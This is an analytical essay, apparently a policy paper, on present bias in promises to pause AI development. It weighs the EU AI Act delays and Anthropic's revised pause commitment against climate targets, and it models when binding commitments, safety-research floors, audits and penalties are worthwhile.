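The participants' priorities also changed, most visibly when a new US administration took office before the Paris summit. A shared threshold needs agreement, so one important government could have blocked it even if all the others were patient and sincere.

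Drafts and minutes from the months between the summits would distinguish these explanations. If officials circulated proposals and some governments rejected them, disagreement was the cause. If nobody wrote proposals, the governments probably either kept putting off the work or had never given it much priority. Private forecasts from the time of the Seoul summit could help show which.

### The EU's new dates

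The EU's delay looks more like the beta-delta pattern, because the EU kept its duties for high-risk AI and moved them to later dates, as a naive planner would. But the Commission's main reason, that standards and enforcement authorities were not ready, is easy to check and largely convincing. Companies would have struggled to comply without standards explaining how.

This does not explain why the preparations were late. Standards bodies and national governments may have put off unpleasant work, underestimated how long it would take, or expected the EU to postpone the rules. The Commission also wanted to lower costs for businesses, which would have been attractive even if the standards had been ready.

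The EU has kept some of its dates, such as those for the rules on general-purpose models, but these may have been easier to keep because many of the affected companies are American. Comparing the standards bodies' dated progress reports with their original schedules would show whether officials had foreseen the delay. December 2027 will provide a better test, because if the standards and authorities are ready by then and the EU postpones the duties again, its main reason for the first delay will no longer apply.

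### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic withdrew its general promise before any pause was publicly due, so it did not simply defer a pause to the next threshold. The company could still have been reacting to the prospect of an imminent pause, if it privately expected to miss its own standards soon. Internal assessments from late 2025 and early 2026 could confirm or rule this out.

Competition, which Jared Kaplan cited at the time, fits the public evidence better. Anthropic still intends to delay if it leads the race and the danger is significant, which resembles the leader's strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Anthropic believes it is more careful than its rivals, it has another reason not to fall behind in Tan's model, though that belief could also be a convenient excuse.

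Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence was not new information. It may have misjudged how many of them, and how many governments, would follow its example. That would be a mistake about other people's behaviour, not about its own β. The testing problem it raises is also real, because a company cannot reliably obey a trigger that its tests cannot detect. But uncertainty about a threshold can be a reason for more caution as well as less, as it was when Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

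The best evidence for present bias is that Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to have to meet, about a week before that decision. Tightening security against sophisticated insiders had been a future burden and was becoming immediate. Anthropic may equally have concluded that the original standard was badly designed. Dated records of when its staff first raised the problem, and of what they had learned since writing the standard, would help distinguish these explanations.

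Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model by at least six weeks makes complete insincerity less likely, but a short delay is weak evidence of whether it would accept a long and expensive one. The limits that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November could provide a stronger test. If every leading developer accepted limits that outsiders could verify, and Anthropic reached a limit and then postponed its own pause, competition would no longer be a good explanation for the postponement.

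## What climate targets show about putting the hard part last

Governments and companies have been promising to slow AI for only about three years, so few of their promises have fallen due more than once. Climate policy has a much longer record, because governments have promised for decades to make expensive cuts in greenhouse gas emissions later. Many of their targets are backloaded, meaning they require small cuts at first and large ones close to a distant deadline. A promise to pause AI at a future capability threshold is an extreme case of backloading, because it requires nothing until the threshold is reached.

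Britain's quotas for electric cars are a typical backloaded target. Electrical Review's *Government shifts gears on ZEV mandate, relaxes 2030 date for hybrids* lists the share of each manufacturer's sales that must be electric: 28 per cent in 2025, 33 per cent in 2026, 38 per cent in 2027 and 52 per cent in 2028. The quota for 2030 is 80 per cent. The quota rises by 5 percentage points a year until 2027, then by an average of 14 a year until 2030.

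### Good reasons to start slowly

A government without present bias might also choose a backloaded target. Cars and power stations last for many years, and replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. Clean technology tends to get cheaper. Ordinary discounting also favours later costs, so at 3 per cent a year, a cost of 10 due in twenty years counts as about 5.5 today.

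Even the fastest emissions cuts that researchers now think possible start slowly. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by Climate Action Tracker, which rates national climate policies, describes a path on which global emissions fall each year by about 4 per cent until 2030, 7 per cent in the early 2030s and 9 per cent from 2035 to 2050.

Waiting for cheaper technology has a limit, however. Solar panels became cheap partly because earlier customers bought expensive ones, which gave manufacturers the sales and experience to lower their prices. If every country had waited for the price to fall, it would have fallen much more slowly.

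### How a present-biased plan slips

In this illustration, a country has to cut its annual emissions by 66 million tonnes over three five-year terms, each under a different government. A cut of a given size costs half as much in the second term as in the first, and one-third as much in the third, because technology improves. Doubling the cut within a term quadruples its cost, because owners have to scrap more equipment early. There is no ordinary discounting, so δ is 1.

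| | First term | Second term | Third term | Total cost (cheapest plan = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan (β = 1) | 11 | 22 | 33 | 100 |
| First government's plan (β = 0.5, naive) | 6 | 24 | 36 | 104 |
| What the governments do (β = 0.5) | 6 | 15 | 45 | 113 |

The first government gives later costs half their weight, so it cuts 6 and leaves 60 to its successors. It expects the second government to cut 24, but that government has the same bias and cuts only 15, which leaves 45 for the third. The target and the deadline are unchanged, but more of the cutting now falls to the third government.

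The third government faces a cost 86 per cent higher than under the cheapest plan, and may prefer to abandon the target or extend the deadline. Even if it makes the whole cut on time, the country will have emitted 85 million tonnes more than under that plan. Foresight helps very little, since a sophisticated first government would cut about 6.5 instead of 6.

Since all these paths are backloaded, we can't tell from a target's shape whether whoever set it is biased. It is better evidence of bias when a government does less than its predecessor planned for it, even though costs and technology have developed as expected.

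### Britain's end date for petrol cars

In November 2020 the British government said it would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2030. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, moved the date to 2035, mainly because electric cars were still expensive to buy. But he kept the quotas for electric car sales, including the 80 per cent quota for 2030, and they took effect in January 2024. Sunak relaxed the distant requirement and kept the near ones, which is the reverse of what present bias predicts.

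Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to restore the 2030 date. In April 2025 it confirmed that date for cars that run only on petrol or diesel, but allowed sales of hybrids until 2035, as RAC's *New petrol and diesel car ban confirmed for 2030* reported. It also relaxed the quotas. According to *Keir Starmer eases pressure on carmakers to sell EVs*, the fine for each car that breaks the quota fell from £15,000 to £12,000, and manufacturers could offset low electric sales with higher sales later. In August 2026, Full Fact's *Is the government on track to phase out new petrol and diesel* still described the law restoring the 2030 date as one Labour said it would pass.

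That month the government opened a review of the quotas. The Department for Transport's *Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate Review* (2026) calls the commitment to the 2030 and 2035 dates "unwavering" but asks for views on changing the annual path towards them. By November there were reports that the 2030 quota might fall from 80 to 60 per cent (Salisbury, 2026, *Reports suggest government set to cut 2030 EV sales target to 60%*). The prime minister said he had not yet decided (Robinson, *No decision yet on ZEV Mandate electric car sales targets relaxation*).

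A quota of 60 per cent would closely resemble the second government's choice in the illustration. All new cars would still have to be zero-emission by 2035, but the increase left for the five years after 2030 would double from 20 percentage points to 40.

Present bias is only one possible reason. The government had promised since 2023 to review the quotas by 2027, so the review itself did not depart from the plan. In 2025 ministers were responding to new American tariffs of 25 per cent on imported cars. Some costs had also risen above the forecasts. According to J.D. Power, Mike Hawes of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the industry's trade body, said that batteries cost 30 per cent more in 2025 than expected in 2021, and that charging at some public points cost 120 per cent more than originally forecast. Hawes speaks for the companies that pay the fines, but anyone can check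 such figures against the forecasts, which is harder with estimates of the danger from AI.

### The EU's 2035 car rule

The EU's current rules require new cars to produce no carbon dioxide from 2035, a reduction of 100 per cent from 2021. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed lowering the required reduction to 90 per cent. In *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035*, Padeanu reported that three of the main political groups in the European Parliament had agreed in October 2026 on 87.5 per cent. The Parliament's environment committee adopted that figure on 4 November by 48 votes to 30.

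| Required cut in emissions from new vehicles | Current rules | Commission's proposal | Committee's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans, 2030 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Cars, 2035 | 100% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Vans, 2035 | 100% | – | 80% |

Manufacturers could also use credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU to offset part of their remaining emissions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). The vote settled only the committee's draft position, and the whole Parliament and the member states would also have to agree before the law could change.

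Politics explains the early weakening of the car target better than present bias does. Present bias alone would not lead a government to weaken a 2035 rule in 2026, when most of the burden is still in the future. Manufacturers do have to invest in new models years in advance, which brings some of the burden forward. But a political bargain can weaken a target however far off its deadline is. Amelang (2026), in *France and Germany strike deal to further weaken EU combustion engine phaseout*, summarised reports that France would support a weaker car rule if Germany supported strict "Buy European" requirements for public subsidies and contracts. Until then, the two governments had been blocking each other.

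Foreign competition and policy may have mattered too. The Department for Transport notes that in February 2026 the United States repealed its federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, and Canada announced that it would replace its electric sales quotas with a different standard. These changes would make a strict rule look riskier to any government that worries about its car industry, even one that is not present-biased.

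### Promises under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own emissions targets and are supposed to strengthen them every five years. The latest round, with targets for 2035, was due in 2025. By September, only 60 countries, responsible for 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced new targets, the Mail & Guardian reported. The head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said the new plans "barely move the needle" on expected warming (Tandon and Keating, 2025, *UNEP*).

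UNEP measures the gap between promises and policies every year. According to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026), UNEP's newest Emissions Gap Report, from October 2026, projects the following warming this century.

| What governments do | Projected warming |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C |
| Also meet all their national targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C |
| Also reach all their net-zero targets | 2.1°C |

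The targets for 2030 and 2035 would reduce warming by only 0.2°C. The net-zero targets, most of which fall due around the middle of the century or later, would reduce it by another 0.5°C. More than two-thirds of the promised reduction therefore comes from the most distant targets. A present-biased government would make such promises, but so would one that expected to be out of office by the deadline, or that hoped other countries would do the work.

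The weak targets for 2035 are harder to explain by present bias alone. A country that refuses to promise large cuts even ten years ahead may be showing ordinary impatience, or it may gain little from its own cuts because the whole world shares the benefit.

The effect of earlier delay is clearer. According to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world could have kept warming within 0.1°C of the 1.5°C limit by cutting emissions by 5 per cent a year from 2019 until 2030. Starting in 2025, it needs to cut them by 5.7 per cent a year until 2035, and warming would still peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C before falling.

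Changing the path can also make a shortfall look smaller. UNEP puts the gap between national targets and its new path at 16 billion tonnes in 2035. Under the path in its previous report, which assumed that cuts began in 2020, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. UNEP had a good reason for the change, since 2020 has passed, and it published both figures. But a reader who compared only the headline gaps could mistake the effect of the new starting date for progress.

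### Targets that governments met or tightened

In 2015 the British government said it would end coal power by 2025. In 2021 it brought the date forward to October 2024, and the last station closed on 30 September 2024. Coal supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity in 2015 but only about 1 per cent by 2023. A tax on the carbon in power-station fuel had made coal more expensive every year since 2013, while wind power became cheaper. Little coal power was left by the time the government moved the date, so the final step was small. Closing a power station is also hard to reverse, so the policy, unlike the climate policies in Karp and Tsur's model, did not need every later government to maintain it.

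Technology also helped China, which promised in 2020 to have at least 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar power by 2030 and got there in 2024. UNEP finds that since the Paris Agreement, wind and solar power have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Cheaper technology makes a promise easier to keep, even for a present-biased government.

Meeting a target early can also mean that it was too easy. In a series of social media posts about the UNEP report, the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj observed that countries on course to meet their targets have typically set themselves much weaker goals than current trends would achieve (Rogelj 2026). Tightening a distant target is weak evidence against present bias. In 2019 Britain raised its legal target for 2050 from an 80 per cent cut in emissions to net zero, but a present-biased government could easily do the same, because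 most of the cost would fall on its successors.

Duties that start soon are better evidence. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 also sets a legal limit on emissions for every five-year period, on the advice of an independent committee. The country stayed within the first three limits, which covered 2008 to 2022, though a recession and the Covid-19 pandemic helped. By 2026 almost one in four new cars was electric, up from fewer than one in fifty in 2019. The annual quotas began only in 2024, so they cannot explain all of that growth, but they gave manufacturers a reason to sell electric cars well before 2030.

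Near-term policies have reduced emissions in other countries as well. UNEP reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies, and EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026) reports that policies for the electricity sector cut its emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with having no such policies.

### From emissions to AI

A plan for an AI pause could include early steps like those that helped with cars and coal. It could require developers to meet a stricter safety duty at each threshold before the one that triggers a pause, so that observers could see whether the plan was slipping before the final date. Observers should also check whether anyone has redefined a threshold or restarted the countdown, as UNEP had to do with its emissions path.

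The economic case for leaving most of the work until last is weaker for AI than for climate. Cutting a tonne of emissions usually gets cheaper with time. A pause may become more expensive at each threshold because customers and investors come to depend more on AI. In the example, its cost rises from 3 to 13. Better models might make safety research more productive and so shorten the pause, but nobody has shown that this saving would exceed the added cost.

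Partial efforts also achieve more in climate policy than in an AI pause. When one country avoids emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, it reduces warming even if other countries emit as much as before. If one AI developer pauses and another builds the same system a few months later, the pause may achieve very little.

Emissions are also much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. UNEP estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, give or take 5.5 billion. That estimate is too uncertain to show a small rise or fall that year, but precise enough to show that emissions are nowhere near a 45 per cent cut. AI developers have no comparable unit for dangerous capabilities. A government that wants to postpone a calendar date has to change it openly, but it can avoid a capability threshold by disputing the test results.

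AI also leaves less time to correct a mistake. Britain announced its changes to the electric car quotas in April 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. If capability thresholds came every six months, at least one would pass during a delay that long.

Some climate damage may be permanent too. Inside Climate News' *Climate 'Overshoot' Is Coming* describes a UNEP warning that ice sheets and ocean currents could pass tipping points that are difficult or impossible to reverse. But governments can still plan to exceed 1.5°C and then return to it by removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, though it is uncertain whether they can remove that much. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, however, they might have no way to regain it.

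Because climate damage is gradual, each delay seems to do little harm. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. A government that expected the next AI threshold to bring a large, sudden danger would have much more reason to act on time than governments have with climate change. But if it could not tell which threshold was the dangerous one, each further step might look as harmless as another year of emissions.

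## When binding is worth its cost if the dangerous threshold is unknown

A government that binds its successor to a pause can prevent a harmful deferral, but it may also force the successor to pause when there is no danger. A small model illustrates this trade-off using the earlier numbers. It does not come from a published paper.

With probability π, the danger at the next threshold is real and will cause harm H unless the government pauses. Otherwise, carrying on is harmless. (In Tan's model of two rival countries, π stood for the probability of safety.) A pause costs c in either case, and δ is 1. The present government does not know whether the danger is real, but the next one will. The present government can set up a commitment now at a cost of κ.

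Even if the next government knows that the danger is real, it defers when βH is below c. With β = 0.7, c = 10 and H = 13, it counts the harm as 9.1 and defers, so without a commitment there is never a pause. The present government could bind it in either of two ways:

- An unconditional commitment forces a pause at the threshold whatever the facts. It avoids expected harm of πH and costs c for certain. All of this lies in the future, so the commitment is worth setting up if κ is below β(πH − c).
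- A verified commitment forces a pause only if the danger proves real. It is worth setting up if κ is below βπ(H − c).

| Probability that the danger is real (π) | Highest κ worth paying, unconditional | Highest κ worth paying, verified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None (value −6.09) | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | None (value −2.45) | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Before setup costs, verified binding is worth β(1 − π)c more than unconditional binding because it avoids the expected cost of needless pauses. Unconditional binding is worthwhile only if π is above c/H, which is 0.77 here. Verified binding can be worthwhile at any π if its setup cost is low enough.

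The next government defers action on a real danger only if c/H is greater than β. In this model, unconditional binding is therefore worthwhile only if π is greater than β. A more biased government would ignore larger dangers, so binding it can be worthwhile at a lower π. For example, with β = 0.3 and H = 30, the next government would still defer, and unconditional binding is worthwhile once π is above one in three.

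If H is above 14.3 and β is 0.7, the next government pauses once it knows the danger is real, even without a commitment. Unconditional binding would then add only needless pauses.

### When tests give no clear answer

The next government may not learn whether a model is dangerous, because tests are often inconclusive. Suppose the tests give a correct answer half the time and no answer otherwise, with π = 0.5 and H = 26. If they show danger, the government counts the harm as 18.2 and pauses on its own. If they give no answer, the expected harm is 13, which the government counts as 9.1, so it defers.

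Present bias leads to the wrong decision only when test results are unclear, so a commitment to pause when tests show danger would change nothing here. A commitment to pause unless tests show safety would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 × (13 − 10) = 1.05. If H were 13, the expected harm in an unclear case would be only 6.5, so pausing would be a mistake and the rule should require proof of danger. The case for making developers prove safety gets stronger as the possible harm increases.

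If tests are never conclusive, only the expected harm πH matters. The next government then wrongly defers whenever πH is between 10 and 14.3, and binding can be worthwhile even if π does not exceed β. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a harm of 130 is enough, because the expected harm is 13.

Tests can also be wrong. With H back at 13, suppose a test detects 80 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases. A commitment to obey it is worthwhile only if π is above 0.29. If the false alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, the commitment would be worthwhile at any π above 0.04. A verified commitment is therefore worthwhile for unlikely dangers only if the test rarely raises false alarms.

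### When the danger could lie at any of several thresholds

Suppose a government is sure that one of the next five thresholds is dangerous but does not know which, and each is equally likely. Crossing the dangerous threshold without a pause causes harm of 15. A pause at any threshold costs 10 and removes the danger for good.

An unbiased government pauses at the first threshold and loses 10. If it waited for the second, its expected loss would be 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. A government with β = 0.7, however, discounts the expected loss from waiting to only 7.7.

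| Threshold | Chance that this is the dangerous one, if the earlier ones were not | Loss from deferring, as a naive government sees it | Loss from deferring, as a sophisticated government sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 25% | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 33% | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 50% | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 100% | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Both governments compare these figures with the 10 they would lose by pausing, so both defer four times and plan to pause at the fifth threshold. There is an 80 per cent chance of a disaster before they get there. Foresight does not help, because each sophisticated government correctly predicts that its successors will wait and still prefers to wait.

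The expected loss is 14, compared with 10 from an immediate pause. Before the first threshold, a sophisticated government would give up as much as 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to commit itself to pausing there. This unconditional commitment is worthwhile because the government is certain that the danger exists. If the chance that any of the five thresholds is dangerous were below two in three, the expected harm would be less than 10 and the pause would not be worthwhile.

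### A floor under safety work

A pause is all-or-nothing, but a government can also bind its successors to something that varies by degree. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person who will later divide a fixed sum between spending and saving. By then the person will know how urgent the spending is, which nobody else can check, but will also be present-biased. The person can rule out some choices beforehand, and often the best restriction is a minimum level of saving, with complete freedom above it.

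A moderate request to save less could reflect either bias or real urgency, so some of these requests are worth allowing. An extreme request exceeds what an unbiased person would want in even the most urgent case, so refusing it loses no useful flexibility.

The same reasoning can set a minimum for safety work. Suppose a later government will divide 100 units of computing power between capability research, which brings benefits immediately, and safety research, which brings them later. Each doubling of the computing power for either kind adds a constant benefit. For capability research, the government multiplies this benefit by an urgency factor θ (theta), which is equally likely to be any value from 0.5 to 1.5.

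The earlier government wants safety research to get 100/(1 + θ) units, which is 40 in the most urgent case and 67 in the least urgent. With β = 0.7, the later government would give it only 32 and 58 in those cases. Under Amador and colleagues' formula, the best floor is the amount the earlier government would choose if urgency equaled its average across the cases where the floor applies.

| β of the later government | Best floor under safety research | Share of cases in which the floor binds |
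|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 42 units | 27% |
| 0.7 | 46 units | 69% |
| 0.5 | 50 units | 100% |

A stronger bias raises the floor and leaves the later government less freedom. With β at 0.5, that government always does the minimum, so the floor in effect determines its choice.

This simple rule is best only if urgent cases do not become rare too quickly. At β = 0.7, over the range where the later government is free to choose, a 1 per cent rise in urgency must not make a case more than about 4.3 per cent less likely. Otherwise, forbidding some intermediate choices as well can help. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected two of the original results and showed that the best rule sometimes includes "money burning", a deliberate waste of resources that makes a tempting choice less attractive.

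A floor applies at every threshold, so nobody needs to know which one is dangerous. But it cannot replace a pause if the next step is too dangerous to take. It is also hard to enforce. Gan notes that an inspector can detect computing power and tell training from everyday use, but has more difficulty telling safety research from capability research. A developer could meet the floor by relabelling its projects.

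### Exemptions and penalties

If an inspector can check the facts at a reasonable cost, a floor can have exemptions. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit to the problem of controlling a biased but better-informed decision-maker. When audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause. The decision-maker chooses freely within the limit and can exceed it only by requesting an audit. If the audit confirms an exceptional need, the decision-maker gets what an unbiased judge would allow, which may be less than it wanted.

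Exemptions can make the ordinary rule stricter. In the example with computing power, suppose an auditor grants exemptions only when urgency is 1.2 or more, which happens in 30 per cent of cases. The best floor for cases without an exemption then rises from 46 to 52 units, because it no longer has to allow for the most urgent cases. A government facing an urgency of 1.5 would get permission to spend as little as 40 units on safety, although it would have preferred 32.

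Auditing every case is never best in this model, however cheap the audits are. If audits are moderately expensive, auditing only middling requests may be better, but the rule-maker must be able to stick to decisions it later regrets. If it can't, it should use a limit with an escape clause whenever any auditing is worthwhile.

Germany's fiscal rule is an example. Until 2010 the government could exceed its borrowing limit if the economy's overall balance was disturbed. The clause now covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan to reduce the extra debt. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe a similar system in world trade, where governments can set any tariff below an agreed cap but must justify going above it.

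A rule also needs a penalty, and societies often have only weak ones. Governments keep within their fiscal limits only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund data cited in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022). The paper's model assumes that penalties hurt society as well as the government, and that they can only be so large. Under these conditions, the best rule usually sets a looser limit than would be best with perfect enforcement, and applies the maximum penalty to any breach rather than small penalties to small breaches.

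They also find that if penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, it is better to keep the limit fairly strict and let the government break it and take the penalty when such needs arise. A single breach therefore does not prove that a pause rule was badly designed. If governments break the rule in ordinary circumstances, the penalty is too weak or the limit too strict.

A penalty for deferring can be smaller if it is immediate. For the pause that costs 10 and avoids harm of 13, an immediate penalty of 0.9 would be enough to stop a government with β = 0.7 from deferring. If the penalty came one threshold later, the government would discount it along with the harm, so the penalty would have to be about 1.3.

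### Promises about risk and promises about delay

The examples so far treat the cost of a pause as known. But a pause until AI is safe enough could last much longer than planned, because nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan studies a regulator that promises both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that limits how far development may fall behind its full-speed schedule.

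In the main scenario, development would take 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 months of delay, for a total of 30. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. If they use all the laboratory's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17, which fits within the 30. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

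Developing a model also takes computing power, so a workable plan needs more than that minimum. Gan's plan is to do a year of safety research first. By then the laboratory's computing power would have quadrupled, so development at the original pace would need only an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. Under this plan, the laboratory could keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the assumed level. Between 57 and 69 per cent, it is unclear whether any plan would work. All these figures depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project and on Gan's assumptions, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

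A government that binds its successors should therefore decide in advance whether to keep its promise about risk or its promise about delay if it cannot keep both. If it fixes the risk, the delay varies. One version of the ceiling causes 25 months of delay if productivity is half what was assumed, and 52 months if it is a quarter. Suppose that 12 months of delay sacrificed 10 units of benefit and avoided 13 units of harm. At the same monthly rate, 25 months would sacrifice about 21 units to avoid the same harm, and the commitment would do more harm than good.

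If the government fixes how developers divide their computing power, the dates are predictable but the risk varies. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would stay in use for longer without becoming safer.

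Putting off a pause can also make it harmful. In a version of the scenario where laboratories keep safety research at its usual level during a pause, a month's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. From about month 16 of the 18, a pause raises that chance, because the model already in use is dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. A government that waits until the danger is obvious could then be right not to pause, though this result assumes that the danger ends when development does.

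Under the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, the regulator caps the technology's scale and revises the cap as it learns, so it doesn't have to fix a date or a final level of risk. Some lessons come only from using the technology on a larger scale and others only with time, and going too far is irreversible. If the company knows more than the regulator and therefore goes more slowly than the cap allows, the regulator does at least as well as it would have by controlling the technology itself.

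Their proof that the regulator will want to keep its own rule assumes that the regulator discounts at a constant rate. The β in their equations is an ordinary discount factor, not present bias. A present-biased regulator might set a strict cap for the next threshold and then relax it when the time comes, just as it would defer a pause. It would still need a commitment, such as a rule set in advance for what evidence is enough to raise the cap.

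### Keeping a later pause possible

A government unsure whether to commit to a pause can at least make sure its successors are able to start one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a pause would work by banning training runs above a set amount of computing power and monitoring large groups of AI chips.

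Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to watch far more hardware. They could not rely on the developer to delete the model, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

Better algorithms also make a computing limit less effective, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. At the lowest rate, a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 1,200 after four years, assuming the same training time. At the highest rate, it would take fewer than 30 chips after two years.

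Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of dangerous models almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips difficult. The political influence of AI companies and a refusal by states to accept inspections are easier to undo. There is no reliable way to tell when it will be too late, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop monitoring technology and require developers to report new capabilities. He expects these steps to cost relatively little but gives no estimate.

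Present bias affects how much such preparations are worth. If the harm is 20, a later government with β = 0.7 that knows the danger is real counts it as 14 and pauses if it still can. Keeping the option open is worth 0.7 × π × (20 − 10) = 7π, where π is the chance of danger, so it is worth 0.7 even when that chance is only one in ten. If the harm is 13, the later government counts it as 9.1, less than the 10 it would lose by pausing, so preserving the option is worth nothing without a commitment. Preparation alone is enough against large dangers that governments can recognise in time, but moderate or uncertain dangers also require some form of binding.

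### The dispute over Anthropic's promise

Defenders of Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause argue that binding promises can distort incentives, but they accept that the original policy did some good. Preventing people from using a model to make weapons requires many teams to cooperate, and a requirement with a clear trigger made that work a priority across the company.

They object mainly to the stricter requirements that would have come next. Anthropic might have had to protect its models against state-backed attackers within about two years, which they thought impossible without stopping development, perhaps for years. A goal that far out of reach gave staff little reason to work steadily towards it. Staff could attempt long shots that would probably waste effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

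If acting on a trigger would be very costly, the people who decide whether a model has reached it also come under pressure. In the earlier example, the test detects 80 per cent of real dangers and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of safe cases, and a commitment to obey it is worth 0.49 when π is 0.5. If pressure on the testers lowers the detection rate to 30 per cent and the false alarm rate to 5 per cent, a commitment with the same wording is worth only 0.14.

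Defenders add that developers may satisfy the letter of a bad rule while neglecting more useful safety work, and that excessive demands could turn people against safety policies generally. They also doubt that a company should pause alone when it cannot show whether its models are safe or dangerous. Outsiders might see such a pause as a false alarm, and competitors would keep developing. In the model's terms, a pause by one company may cost 10 but avoid much less than 13.

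Critics reply that a promise is no commitment if the company can revise it at will. Anthropic always had the right to change its policy, and the policy said the company might do so if competitors did not accept similar limits. The critics argue that a promise matters most when it has become hard to keep, which is also when a company is most likely to find reasons to revise it.

The two sides disagree partly about how much trust a company loses by breaking a promise. Suppose a pause costs 10 now and avoids a later loss of 13. A planner with β = 0.7 would go ahead with it if revising the policy when the pause was due would immediately cost the company 0.9 or more in lost trust. If the loss of trust were smaller, the planner would put off the pause, but the promise would still bring forward cheaper safeguards. This fits Anthropic's record of applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but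 never having to pause.

The objection about incentives is convincing when a requirement is impossible to meet or when the company judges its own tests. It is a reason to choose better requirements and independent testers, but not to let companies change their promises immediately.

A notice period like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested could allow revisions while limiting the effect of present bias. Suppose any change to a pause rule took effect one threshold later. A planner with β = 0.7 that still expected harm of 13 would keep the rule, because one threshold ahead the pause is worth +2.1. If it had learned that the harm was only 9, the pause would be worth −0.7 and it would repeal the rule. But news that arrived after the last date for changes would come too late to prevent a needless pause. The company must also be unable to abolish the notice period, so somebody else has to control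 that part of the rule.

### Whose preferences should count

The case for binding depends on whose valuation one uses. For the pause that costs 10 and avoids harm of 13, the earlier government values a guaranteed pause at +2.1, while the later government values it at −0.9. The pause is worth +3 under the long-run standard that O'Donoghue and Rabin use, which sets β to 1.

The mathematics cannot settle whether the earlier or the later decision-maker is right, because it applies equally well in either case. Amador and colleagues judge the outcome by the earlier self's preferences, but they point out that their results depend only on a disagreement, not on its source. The same equations describe a parent who wants a child to study more and citizens who want their government to spend less than it would like.

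One possible standard for a government is what citizens want. Halac and Yared's 2022 model takes this approach, treating β as the government's distortion and not society's. That is reasonable if the government defers because it expects to lose office and leave the burden to its opponents. It is less convincing if voters have changed their minds, since a new majority has as good a claim to decide as the old one.

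The earlier test, asking the later government whether it would accept the same pause at the following threshold, can help here too. If it says yes, a binding rule holds it to a policy it also wants for its successors. If it says no, the rule would impose its predecessor's views on it. To limit that risk, the rule could lapse after a fixed number of thresholds unless a later government renewed it well before the next pause was due.

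Present bias also distorts the earlier government's choice, because that government bears κ immediately, while the benefits of binding come later. If the danger is certain and κ is 2.5, binding is worthwhile by the long-run standard, because its benefit is 3. A government with β = 0.7 would still refuse, because it values that benefit at only 2.1. Present bias can therefore lead a government to put off the commitment as well as the pause.

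Both governments may fail to represent the people with most to lose, such as citizens of other countries and people not yet born. Counting them raises both H and c, since they could suffer from a disaster but might also benefit from faster progress. Reversibility matters to them too. A later government can usually end a needless pause, although it cannot recover the benefits already lost, but it cannot undo an irreversible danger that an earlier government let developers create.

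## Agencies, statutes and automatic triggers as ways to bind a government

A government that has promised a pause will keep its promise if breaking it costs more than deferring would gain. Take the pause that costs 10 and avoids harm of 13. When the pause is due, a government with β = 0.7 values avoiding the harm at 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, so it gains 10 − 9.1 = 0.9 by deferring. An arrangement is therefore strong enough if it adds an immediate cost of more than 0.9 to deferral, whether in effort, votes or money.

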